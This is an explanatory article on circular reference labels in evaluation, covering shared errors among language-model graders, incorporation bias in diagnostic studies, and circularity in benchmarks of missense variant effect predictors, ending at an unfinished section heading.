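# Circularity between model outputs and evaluation labels

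## What makes a label circular, and how far can it inflate a score?

Researchers usually measure a model by comparing its outputs with answers they treat as correct. The comparison means little if the model helped produce those answers. This can happen openly, as when one language model marks the work of another, or almost invisibly, as when a specialist glances at a program's output before recording a diagnosis. Medical researchers described the problem long before language models existed, and it now affects both clinical genetics and the evaluation of AI systems.

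Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, trained a model to outline the vertebrae and discs in MRI scans of the neck, then scored its predictions on 76 scans against two sets of labels. They used the Dice score, which measures how far two outlines overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions scored 0.897 against outlines that radiologists had checked and revised, and 0.973 against outlines drawn by a related model. The two models had trained partly on the same expert outlines, so they made many of the same mistakes, and the second comparison counted those shared mistakes as correct.

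Switching from expert to model-made labels also changed the results of the team's 63 statistical tests for differences in performance by sex, race and age. None were significant with expert labels, but 11 were with model-made labels, all of them comparisons of age groups. The gap between the best and worst age groups shrank from 2.7 Dice points to 0.6, but the scores within each group clustered so tightly near perfect agreement that the tests could detect the smaller gap.

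### Circular labels and training overlap

A reference label is the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they score a model. It is also called "ground truth", although many labels are less reliable than that term implies. An independent label is a reference label that someone made without seeing or using any output of the models under test. A circular label is a reference label that depends on the output of the model under test, or of a model with similar errors. The sister model's outlines of the neck were circular in this sense even though the tested model played no part in making them. An independent label can still be wrong, but its errors have no particular reason to match the model's.

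Training overlap is a different fault, in which the test items, or items closely related to them, were in the model's training data, so the model can reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Using new test items removes the overlap but does not fix a circular label. The 76 neck scans were new to both models, and the score still rose by nearly eight points.

The term "circularity" can mislead here, because geneticists often use it for overlap between training and assessment data. *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning* (Livesey and Marsh, 2022) defines data circularity as the re-use of a predictor's training data to assess it. Geneticists divide this fault into type 1 and type 2.

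Duplicate items and wrong labels can bias a score in opposite directions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them raised measured accuracy, while removing duplicate pages lowered it. The wrong labels may not have come from a model, but a system that scores 98.8% on this test must have reproduced most of them.

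Mistakes can pass from labels to a model as well as from a model to labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant had been trained on other images from the public repository that supplied the reference labels. Measured against those labels, its help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a significant gain. On the 27 images that a new panel of one radiologist and two residents could settle, accuracy against the panel's labels rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant.

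Neither definition quite fits this case, since the repository's labels did not depend on the assistant and the test images were new to it. But when the assistant made a mistake that was also in the repository's labels, a student who followed the assistant still got the point. The study is weak evidence by itself, because losing 23 of 50 images makes any gain harder to detect and the panel's members agreed only modestly before they conferred.

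### How a model reaches its own labels

A model's output can get into the reference labels by five routes:

- An expert weighs the output as evidence, as clinical geneticists do under PP3 and BP4, two criteria that let a predictor's score count for or against calling a DNA change disease-causing.
- An annotator sees the output as a suggestion before settling on an answer.
- The model, or a close relative of it, does the grading.
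- The model's output decides which test items stay in the set, or which answers someone corrects.
- People act on the prediction, and their action shapes what anyone later records as the outcome.

The grading route is the easiest to spot. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge long research reports, took its preference labels from the scores of two language models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini. The paper concedes that testing other language models on such labels "could be self-fulfilling", but responds that people verified every label. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a study of automated report evaluation, warns that a writer and a grader may also share an underlying model or a similar prompt unintentionally.

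Selection is harder to notice, because each surviving label may look sound on its own. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that when benchmark builders keep the images that models fail on, they collect a disproportionate number with wrong labels. A model's failure may mean that the image is hard or that its label is wrong.

In an old medical example of the last route, the prediction's influence on events made it look worse than it was. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) discusses a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen signals appendicitis in children. Among 1,366 children whose appendix had been removed, 96% of those with appendicitis had the pain, and so did 95% of those without appendicitis. The pain looked useless as a sign because surgeons seldom operated on children who lacked it, so the study missed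 the children in whom its absence had correctly pointed away from appendicitis.

### The arithmetic of copied labels

Suppose that a random share c of the labels copies the output of model B, and that the remaining labels are correct. Take any predictor with true accuracy a, and let g be its agreement with B, meaning the share of items on which the two give the same answer. The predictor scores a on the correct labels and g on the copied ones, so its overall score is

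score = (1 − c)a + cg

and the distortion is c(g − a). B always agrees with itself, so for B the value of g is 1.

Now suppose A is right 80% of the time and B 75%, on a task with two equally common classes, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60) or both are wrong (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05), so g is 65% for A. If 30% of the labels are copied from B, A scores 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 65% = 75.5% and B scores 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 100% = 82.5%, which puts the worse model seven points ahead. The two models tie when one label in eight is copied from B, and B ranks above A when the share is any larger.

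Models that resemble B collect part of its bonus. To see how much, one needs the chance that two models err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

joint error = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where p and q are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Add two more models to the example, C and D, each as accurate as B. C's errors correlate with B's at 0.5, and D's are independent of them.

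| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with B | Score when 30% of labels copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 65% | 75.5% |
| B | 75% | 100% | 82.5% |
| C | 75% | 81.3% | 76.9% |
| D | 75% | 62.5% | 71.3% |

C and D are equally good, yet C scores more than five points higher than D and also beats A. With two classes, a model gains from the copied labels if it repeats more than half of B's mistakes. With more answer options, it has to give the same wrong answer as B, which is a stricter condition, though real models meet it surprisingly often.

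*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. The study then used individual models' answers as the labels for all the others, which amounts to setting c to 100%. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones, since a model gets no credit for being right where the judge is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model graders also gave higher scores to other models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of the effect remained after controlling for accuracy, so it goes beyond self-preference,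 a grader's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

Systematic errors in reference answers leave rankings undistorted only if all models have the same value of g − a. Benchmark builders sometimes defend their labels by arguing that such errors affect all models equally, as *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) does for its reference answers, which came from GPT-5 Mini. The paper also argues that a wrong reference answer would have shown up, because at least one leading model would have departed from it and lost points. That check misses the mistakes that the leading models share with GPT-5 Mini.

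The value of c in practice is hard to determine because few benchmarks record who wrote what. One exception is *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers. Two language models produced about 34% of the revisions to the reference answers in its development and test sets, and people produced the rest. That figure is best read as an upper bound on c, because the models were rewording replies that the papers' authors had given to reviewers, and a reworded answer contains a model's mistake only if the rewording introduced one.

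Imperfect labels don't always change a ranking. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), one author labelled 250 social-service notes by hand without seeing the existing lower-grade labels, then rescored three classifiers against the new ones. The scores changed, but the order stayed the same. On the hand labels, the classifiers scored 0.598, 0.502 and 0.388 on a scale from 0 to 1. With gaps of about 0.1, the order can hold even if the labels favour some classifiers considerably more than others, but rankings based on smaller gaps are at risk.

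Many predictors give a graded score rather than the yes-or-no answer that accuracy requires. The usual measure for these is AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Circular labels can inflate AUROC too. If every label is set by whether B's score passes some cutoff, every positive case scores above every negative one, and B's AUROC is 1 regardless of the correct answers.

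Researchers compare whole leaderboards using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Kendall's version is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Swapping the top two of five models only lowers it to 0.8, so it can be high even when the wrong model is ranked first. *CyclicJudge* (2026) therefore also counts how often the top-ranked model changes. On one benchmark of five models, a single randomly chosen model judge ranked a different model first than the full panel of judges did in more than half of the repetitions. On a second benchmark, this happened in 20% of repetitions, although Kendall's coefficient was 0.91.

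### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

The copying formula doesn't depend on the number of test items, so a larger test gives the same wrong ranking with smaller standard errors. The standard error of B's 82.5% score is about 1.2 points with 1,000 items and about 0.12 with 100,000.

Collecting several model opinions on each item helps for a while and then stops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, took five openly available models with two styles of prompt each, and had these ten judges pick the better response in 1,133 pairs with trusted answers. The judges' errors correlated at 0.21 on average. The team converts n judges with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

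n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges count as 3.5 independent ones. The expression cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding more judges with that correlation would never bring the count to five. The errors of three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. They were still the much more accurate panel, with 93% of majority votes correct, so the correlation is not a reason to prefer weak judges. But agreement among the three is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

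Repeated checking can do harm if the checker ignores a bias that the checks share. Suppose a quality controller believes that each check is 80% reliable and independent of the others. If the controller starts at even odds, each pass multiplies the odds that the label is right by four, and five passes raise them to 1,024 to 1. But if a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, produced all five passes, they provide almost no evidence that the label is right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove more generally that under a persistent shared bias, updating as if the judgements were independent can make one arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

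Choosing judges from different companies is a weak remedy for shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from the same provider (correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models by reading true-or-false verdicts off their internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the activations. There is also no general way to detect shared errors without trusted labels. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite, the contradiction reveals the error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their agreement looks the same as agreement on a fact.

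### Incorporation bias

Diagnostic medicine has long called this incorporation bias. It arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard, the procedure that decides who has the disease. Kohn and colleagues cite a study that reported how well troponin T, a protein in the blood, predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin T. A subtler example is a study of heart failure in which two cardiologists settled each diagnosis from the patient's chart, including the chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor, but this result mainly reflects the cardiologists' use of the X-ray in making the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses a separate term, diagnostic review bias, for cases where someone reads the reference scan while knowing the test result. Kohn and colleagues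 treat a failure to blind the reviewers as incorporation too.

The textbook view is that incorporation raises both sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the test flags) and specificity (the share of healthy ones whom it clears). Kohn and colleagues add that when a reference standard is merely imperfect, the test looks worse than it is if the two make errors independently, but generally looks better if their errors are correlated. Whooping cough is an example of correlated errors. A genetic test found 10 of 27 true infections, a sensitivity of 37%. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, found only eight, and the genetic test was positive in five of those, so its sensitivity measured against culture was 62.5%.

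Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016), in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, simulated testing for the protein 14-3-3, a marker for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease that is also one of the clinical criteria for diagnosing it. Across 378 scenarios, scoring the marker against those criteria overstated specificity by up to 20 points. Estimated sensitivity ranged from 26 points too low to 24 too high, but it was too high in more than three quarters of the scenarios. In the scenario the team judged most realistic, both figures were about five points too high.

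Autopsy, which the team treated as a perfect standard, did worse on specificity in the same scenario. Doctors order autopsies more often in puzzling cases, so in the simulation 54% of the marker's false alarms got an autopsy, compared with only 21% of its correct all-clears. A true specificity of 70% is then measured as 47%. An independent label doesn't prevent bias if the model's output decides who gets one. The best compromise for specificity was to use autopsy where it existed and the clinical criteria elsewhere, which cut the overstatement to between 0 and 10 points.

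There is much less evidence from real studies. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2004), in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, reported that evidence on incorporation bias was lacking. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) then compared 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick patients divided by the odds in healthy ones. The ratio was 1.4 times as high in studies with incorporation as in the others, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8. For a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, a factor of 1.4 would make both look like roughly 83%, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 77% and 87%. Only 24 of the 487 studies had incorporation, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a large one. The 60% figure on the incorporation bias page of Catalog of Bias, an online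 reference work, actually concerns studies with two or more reference standards.

Worster and Carpenter (2008) argue in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* that this bias, which usually inflates a test's measured performance, matters mainly when the test looks excellent. They consider a study of scans for blocked brain shunts in children, where the surgeons who gave the final verdict had seen the scans. The scans still performed poorly, so their true performance was probably even worse, and the study's conclusion stood.

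This works for a test judged alone but fails in a comparison, because under the copying formula the test whose output did not enter the labels loses points. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for infection in newborns. In ten of them, the reference standard included the older test that researchers were comparing with procalcitonin, such as C-reactive protein. The older test in those studies corresponds to B in the arithmetic, and procalcitonin to A.

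## How did geneticists discover circularity in their benchmarks?

Sequencing a patient's genes often reveals missense variants, DNA changes that swap one amino acid in a protein for another. Some cause disease and some are harmless, but *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (2023) reports that the clinical significance of the vast majority of those seen in people is unknown. Laboratory experiments can determine a particular variant's effect, but sequencing finds variants faster than laboratories can test them. Clinics therefore also use variant effect predictors, programs that score how likely a variant is to damage a protein or cause disease. The many available predictors often disagree, so researchers compare them on lists of variants that specialists have classified as pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign. A common source is ClinVar, a public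 US archive of classifications that come mainly from testing laboratories. But developers train their predictors on the same kinds of lists, which makes it hard to keep the test data separate from the training data.

In *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015) showed how badly this could mislead. They tested ten tools on five datasets and compared them with Condel and Logit, two methods that combine the scores of several tools into one. The ten tools included PolyPhen-2 and SIFT, which were already in wide use; phyloP and GERP++, which measure how little a position in the genome has changed during evolution; and two versions of FatHMM. Two of the datasets, HumVar and ExoVar, were existing collections. The team made the other three, VariBenchSelected, predictSNPSelected and SwissVarSelected, by removing overlapping variants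 from existing collections, so that fewer tools would be tested on variants they had trained on.

The study distinguished two types of circularity. In type 1, the same variant is in both the training data and the test data. HumVar, for instance, is also the training set of one version of PolyPhen-2. In type 2, the training and test data contain different variants of the same protein. Geneticists still use these terms, for example in the review *From conservation scores to language models*. Removing shared variants from the test data deals with type 1 but not with type 2, which produced the study's most striking result.

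### FatHMM-W and the protein majority vote

FatHMM-W, the weighted version of FatHMM, led on four of the five datasets. Its performance then dropped on SwissVarSelected.

Both versions of FatHMM use related protein sequences to estimate how unusual the new amino acid is at its position. FatHMM-W then adjusts this estimate according to how many disease-causing and neutral variants are known in the same protein family. If most of the known variants cause disease, FatHMM-W scores every variant in the family as more damaging, including the harmless ones.

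To test how well a predictor could do with this kind of information alone, Grimm and colleagues used a rule they called the protein majority vote. It scores a variant by the share of pathogenic variants among those known in the same protein. The rule outperformed FatHMM-W even though it ignores which amino acid changed and where, and so gives two variants of one protein the same score even if one is lethal and the other harmless.

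The rule succeeded because 4,425 of the 4,490 proteins in VariBenchSelected (98.6%) had only pathogenic or only neutral variants. The other 65 had both. Some of this is automatic, since a protein with a single listed variant can't have both. But when a protein had several variants, the label of one almost always matched the labels of the others. A tool that relies on this pattern will perform worse when the pattern weakens, which would explain the drop on SwissVarSelected.

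The majority vote is much less useful to a clinician, who often has to judge a variant in a gene that has both harmful and harmless variants. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms on Clinically Relevant Missense Variants*, Qorri, Takács and colleagues (2022) compiled a list of 151 variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1, 59 pathogenic and 92 benign. The majority vote would give every variant on the list the same score, about 0.39, so it could not separate the pathogenic variants from the benign ones.

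### What this did to combined predictors

A combination of several tools should usually predict better than any one of them, because some of their mistakes cancel out. But Grimm and colleagues point out that in a comparison that ignores circularity, a confounded tool may appear to outperform even an optimized combination. A laboratory that believed such a ranking might have dropped a sound combination in favour of FatHMM-W alone.

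Adding FatHMM-W to the combination does not solve the problem. Developers set each component's weight by fitting the combination to labelled variants. If a component does well on those variants because it was trained on them, or because the variants in each protein mostly share one label, it gets too much weight. The combination then relies on that component even for genes where it has no such advantage. A fair test of a combined predictor also has to exclude every component's training variants, not just those used to fit the combination.

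Later evidence fits this account. In *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* (2017), Ghosh, Oak and Plon tested 25 predictors on 14,819 missense variants from ClinVar. They then built a set of 4,192 variants in which every gene had equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants. On this set, any rule that gives all variants of a gene the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because each score is equally common in the two classes. FatHMM's performance fell on the balanced set. MetaSVM, MetaLR and M-CAP, three combined predictors that use FatHMM's score as an input, also showed signs of type 2 circularity when the team compared their results on the balanced set and on VariBenchSelected. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets differ in more than their balance.

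A confounded component doesn't necessarily ruin a combination. REVEL, which combines 13 tools including FatHMM, was among the best predictors throughout the 2017 study.

Ghosh and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on agreement between tools. Of 7,346 variants that ClinVar listed as benign, five commonly used predictors all called 773 (10.5%) pathogenic. All five called a pathogenic variant benign in under 1% of cases. Some of the 773 may be errors in ClinVar, but expert panels had confirmed 87 of the benign variants that at least half of a larger group of 18 predictors called pathogenic. These predictors share many of their errors, as the language model judges in the previous section did.

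### Circular labels are a separate problem

Grimm's two types, which concern the data that developers trained on and the mix of labels within each protein, are forms of training overlap. The study did not test whether the labels were circular, meaning that predictors had helped to produce them.

A laboratory might call a new variant pathogenic partly because PolyPhen-2 scored it as damaging. If PolyPhen-2 was never trained on this variant, there is no type 1 circularity. If the gene also has equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, the majority vote gains nothing from it. Yet the benchmark still counts PolyPhen-2 as correct for agreeing with a label it influenced, and neither the "Selected" filters nor a gene-balanced test would prevent this. The FatHMM-W result therefore does not measure how often laboratories' use of predictors biases the labels, or by how much.

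### Later tests of type 1

Qorri and colleagues measured how overlap between training and test data affected the scores of seven machine-learning predictors. They compared results on 404 variants that none of the predictors had trained on with results on 1,053 variants that overlapped with the training data to varying degrees. The median AUROC was 0.81 without overlap and 0.87 with it. The median Matthews correlation, which measures how well predicted classes match the reference classes (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing and negative values are worse), rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

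The ranking changed too. By Matthews correlation, the predictor PMut moved from third place to first. In the Qorri comparison, PolyPhen-2's HumVar version fell from second to fourth by AUROC because other predictors gained more, even though its own AUROC rose. The two sets contained different variants, so easier cases may explain some of the general rise. The top three predictors were within 0.03 of each other on the clean set, so a small advantage from overlap was enough to reorder them.

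The ranking was steadier in the 2017 comparison. Ghosh and colleagues selected variants by date so that most predictors could not have trained on them. One set held 6,949 variants that had entered ClinVar between October 2015 and December 2016, and the other held 5,102 that were new between September 2016 and March 2017. The team also tested the predictors on sets with particular tools' training variants removed. Across all these sets, the five best predictors, each with an AUROC above 0.9, stayed in much the same order, and REVEL did best.

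These findings are compatible. Repeated variants can inflate scores without changing the order of the top-ranked tools, if those tools gain similar amounts or their scores are far enough apart. But a time window does not remove type 2 circularity, because most new variants are in genes that already have classified ones, so the windows alone would not have exposed FatHMM's dependence on the gene.

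Geneticists sometimes cannot check directly whether a predictor was trained on a benchmark's test variants. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (2022), a benchmark for an inherited heart disease, attempted this check for its ten best predictors. REVEL, FatHMM and, in part, MISTIC had used pathogenic variants from the Human Gene Mutation Database, but for licensing reasons their developers could not disclose which ones. The team tried to rebuild the training sets of some other tools from published descriptions, but could not be sure the results were accurate.

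### Later tests of type 2

Type 2 circularity was easier to overlook because it could affect a test that contained no repeated variants. *iFish* (2016), which introduced a predictor of the same name, noted that earlier evaluations had often ignored this type. The paper tested the predictor separately on "pure" genes, whose variants all belonged to one class, and "mixed" genes, which had variants of both. A predictor that relies on which gene a variant is in should do well on the pure set and badly on the mixed one.

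*Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* (Lin, Wells and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison for seven predictors, including VariPred itself, which builds on a language model trained on protein sequences. FatHMM showed the expected pattern, with a Matthews correlation of 0.327 on pure proteins and 0.183 on mixed ones, though the paper's discussion gives the mixed-protein figure as 0.071. MetaLR showed a smaller gap, with 0.221 on pure proteins and 0.187 on mixed ones.

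FatHMM's advantage on pure proteins is probably larger than those numbers suggest. Only 77 of the 1,837 variants in the pure set were pathogenic, compared with 738 of 1,603 in the mixed set, and the Matthews correlation tends to be lower when one class is rare. A predictor that got 70% of each class right would score 0.40 on the mixed set but only 0.17 on the pure one. FatHMM still scored higher on the pure set. However, the pure set has few pathogenic variants, and its labels are doubtful, since 22 of the 69 variants it shared with ClinVar had contradictory labels.

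The doubtful labels matter more for the paper's conclusion about VariPred, which scored 0.466 on the mixed set and −0.145 on the pure one. Lin and colleagues take this drop as a sign that type 2 circularity does not confound their model. But the negative score means VariPred did worse than guessing on the pure set, which a lack of gene-level shortcuts can't explain by itself. Faulty labels may be part of the reason.

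In another, more informative experiment, the team retrained VariPred so that no protein in the training data shared more than 30% of its sequence with a protein in the test data. The Matthews correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.91. Training on related proteins had probably improved VariPred's scores, although the model still did well without them.

Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested a modern counterpart of the majority vote in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, which evaluated 60 predictors for CAGI, a recurring community test of programs that interpret genomes. They used 10,456 variants in 2,115 genes, all newly classified after the challenge closed in October 2021. To guard against overlap, they left out any variant that affected the same codon (the three DNA letters that specify one amino acid)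 as a variant in the older data. They then scored each remaining variant by the share of pathogenic variants among those that databases had already recorded in its gene.

This rule, which doesn't examine the variant at all, reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these data, about as high as the best score based on evolutionary conservation. The best predictors reached 0.88, or 0.92 if they also used a variant's frequency in the population.

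When the CAGI team gave every gene equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, many combined predictors did worse, but predictors not trained on clinical labels, such as AlphaMissense and CADD, did not. One would expect this if models trained on clinical databases learn which genes have mostly pathogenic labels.

Some of that knowledge is legitimate, because some genes tolerate changes better than others and a predictor can reasonably treat a new variant in an intolerant gene as more suspicious. Other imbalances arise because researchers study some genes and diseases more than others, or because of how laboratories test patients. Rastogi and colleagues describe separating these causes as an ongoing challenge, so a predictor's drop in score on gene-balanced data doesn't measure how much of its original score was undeserved.

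## How do predictor scores enter the clinical labels themselves?

The rules that clinical laboratories follow explicitly let predictor scores influence a variant's label. These rules, published in 2015 by the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), contain 28 criteria for or against a variant causing disease. Some criteria concern how common the variant is, which patients carry it, whether it follows the disease through families, or what it does to the protein in a laboratory test. Two concern computer predictions. PP3 counts a predictor's score towards a pathogenic label, and BP4 counts it towards a benign one.

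The first letters of a code give its direction and default strength, so PP3 is the third criterion for pathogenicity at the "supporting" level, which is the weakest. The 2015 rules listed which combinations of criteria were enough for each class. Tavtigian and colleagues later translated the list into odds and then into points, as Laner (2026) explains in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*.

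| Strength of evidence | Points | Multiplies the odds of pathogenicity by |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 |

Evidence that a variant is benign subtracts points on the same scale. A total of 10 or more makes a variant pathogenic, 6 to 9 likely pathogenic, and 0 to 5 a variant of uncertain significance. Negative totals make it likely benign or benign. The system starts from an assumed 10% chance that the variant is pathogenic, or odds of 1 to 9. Six points multiply those odds by about 81 and raise the probability to 90%, the minimum for likely pathogenic.

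### From evidence to a ClinVar record

Faults in the gene CYP1B1 can cause glaucoma in childhood. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* classifies a missense variant that replaces the alanine at position 237 of the protein with glutamate. The variant met three criteria:

- PM3, at the strong level (4 points). This covers patients with a recessive disease who carry the variant along with a disease-causing variant on the other copy of the gene.
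- PM2, at the supporting level (1 point). This covers variants that are absent from the general population or very rare in it.
- PP3, at the supporting level (1 point).

The total is six points, the minimum for "likely pathogenic". Without PP3, the variant would have five points, about an 81% probability of being pathogenic, and the label "uncertain significance".

Other evidence can also outweigh a predictor. Another variant in the same gene gained two points from PP3 at the moderate level but lost four because it was too common in the population. Its total of −2 made it likely benign, so a benchmark that includes it will count the predictor as wrong. These labels therefore do not simply copy the predictor, and the share of labels that used PP3 is not c in the copying formula.

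Laboratories submit their classifications to ClinVar. According to ClinVar's documentation, its staff neither calculate nor curate them. When laboratories disagree, ClinVar reports a conflict, unless an expert panel or practice guideline has classified the variant, in which case it reports that classification. Submitters can choose to include the total number of points.

Benchmark builders usually count pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants as positive cases and benign and likely benign ones as negative, and discard the rest. *Interpreting rare missense variants in ABCB4 using ACMG recommended in silico tools* used ClinVar labels this way to compare predictors for a liver disease gene. It kept only labels that laboratories had last evaluated after 2015, to match the publication of the rules. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that laboratories could have counted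 PP3 or BP4 toward any of them.

Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor*, note that most predictors are trained on labelled variants from databases such as ClinVar, and warn that existing predictors may have influenced those labels. A new predictor trained on labels influenced this way will partly reproduce the older predictors' judgements. It may then score well on a benchmark whose labels the older predictors also influenced, even if nobody has used it to classify a patient's variant.

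A predictor's score can also enter a label indirectly. The 2015 rules included PP5, which let a laboratory count another reputable source's classification as evidence. If the first laboratory had relied on PP3 and the second then added PP3 itself, the same prediction counted twice. Laner now treats PP5 as invalid and advises curators never to adopt a classification without looking for the evidence behind it, except for curated expert data.

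### What changes without the predictor's point

In *Evaluating the impact of in silico predictors on clinical variant classification*, Wilcox, Sarmady and colleagues (2021) measured how much these labels depend on predictors. They took 727 missense variants from the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a US programme whose expert panels classify variants and record every criterion they use. Nearly all the variants came from 12 panels. They removed PP3 or BP4 wherever a panel had applied it and reclassified the variant using the remaining evidence.

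| Panel's class | Variants | With the matching predictor criterion | Changed without it | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 189 | 149 (PP3) | 21 (14%) | Likely pathogenic |
| Likely pathogenic | 215 | 147 (PP3) | 36 (24%) | Uncertain |
| Likely benign | 46 | 14 (BP4) | 9 (64%) | Uncertain |
| Benign | 84 | 7 (BP4) | 0 | None |

Of the 429 variants with either criterion, 66 (15%) changed class. PP3 and BP4 were used for 55% of the 727 variants according to the preprint's abstract, but 59% according to its main text. The abstract of the journal version, *Evaluating the impact of in silico predictors on clinical variant classification* (2022), also gives 55%. The difference is probably between counting PP3 alone (400 variants, 55%) and counting both criteria (429, 59%).

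No variant moved between the pathogenic and benign sides. Each change was a single step, and the 21 variants that fell from pathogenic to likely pathogenic would still be positive cases in most benchmarks. The other 45 would drop out because they would no longer have a definite label. They make up 36 of the 404 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants (8.9%) and 9 of the 130 benign or likely benign ones (6.9%). The predictor's point therefore mostly affects whether a variant gets a definite label. It is often not enough to produce one, since half of the uncertain variants already had PP3.

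*The Performance of In Silico Prediction Tools for Variant Curation*, a study of cancer genes, gives a similar estimate. Of 721 pathogenic missense variants taken from ClinGen's records in 2022, 629 met the standard for likely pathogenic or pathogenic without PP3, about 13% fewer.

Both estimates come from expert panels. Ordinary laboratories may have data on fewer patients and so rely more on predictors, but ClinVar's records don't generally show which labels would change without the predictor scores. The share of circular labels in ClinVar as a whole is therefore unknown.

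### How correct labels can inflate a score

A predictor can gain from this process even if every label is right. Suppose 1,000 variants are truly pathogenic and a predictor flags 80% of them. Other evidence is enough to give 700 of the variants a definite label. The remaining 300 have five points each and need PP3 to reach six.

The predictor flags 240 of those 300, and they enter the benchmark as likely pathogenic. It misses the other 60, which stay uncertain, so the benchmark leaves them out. Among the 700 that did not need PP3, the predictor flags 560. The benchmark therefore holds 940 variants, of which the predictor flags 800, and its measured sensitivity is 85.1%. All 940 labels are correct, but the measured sensitivity is too high because the benchmark excludes 60 of the predictor's 200 misses.

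If s is the true sensitivity and k is the share of pathogenic variants that need the predictor's point, then

measured sensitivity = s / (1 − k + ks)

The benchmark does not inflate the score of a rival predictor whose errors are independent of the first one's. If the rival also flags 80% of pathogenic variants, it will score 80% on the benchmark, five points below the first predictor. Even with a true sensitivity of 84%, it would rank second. A rival that tends to miss the same variants as the first predictor would also have an inflated score, but by a smaller amount.

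The effect was probably smaller in the data that Wilcox and colleagues studied. Of their 404 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants, 36 needed PP3. If a single predictor had supplied PP3 for all 36 and flagged 80% of the other 368, its measured sensitivity would be 81.8% instead of 80%. The panels used several tools, so most of them would have gained less than that. A bias of one or two percentage points would matter little when comparing a good predictor with a poor one, but the leading predictors often differ by less than that.

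A wrong BP4 could add to the inflation. In the example, suppose that 100 of the 700 variants have exactly six points and that the predictor calls 20 of them benign. BP4 takes a point from each of those 20, so they become uncertain and leave the benchmark too. The predictor still flags 800 variants, but now out of 920, so its sensitivity rises to 87.0%. This seems to have been rare in the ClinGen data, where the panels had applied BP4 to only eight of the 193 uncertain variants.

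Some real labels are wrong. Under the framework, a variant with exactly six points still has a 10% chance of being benign. If PP3 supplied the last point for a benign variant, the predictor's mistake becomes part of the label, which inflates the predictor's evaluation score further.

### Why predictors now count for more

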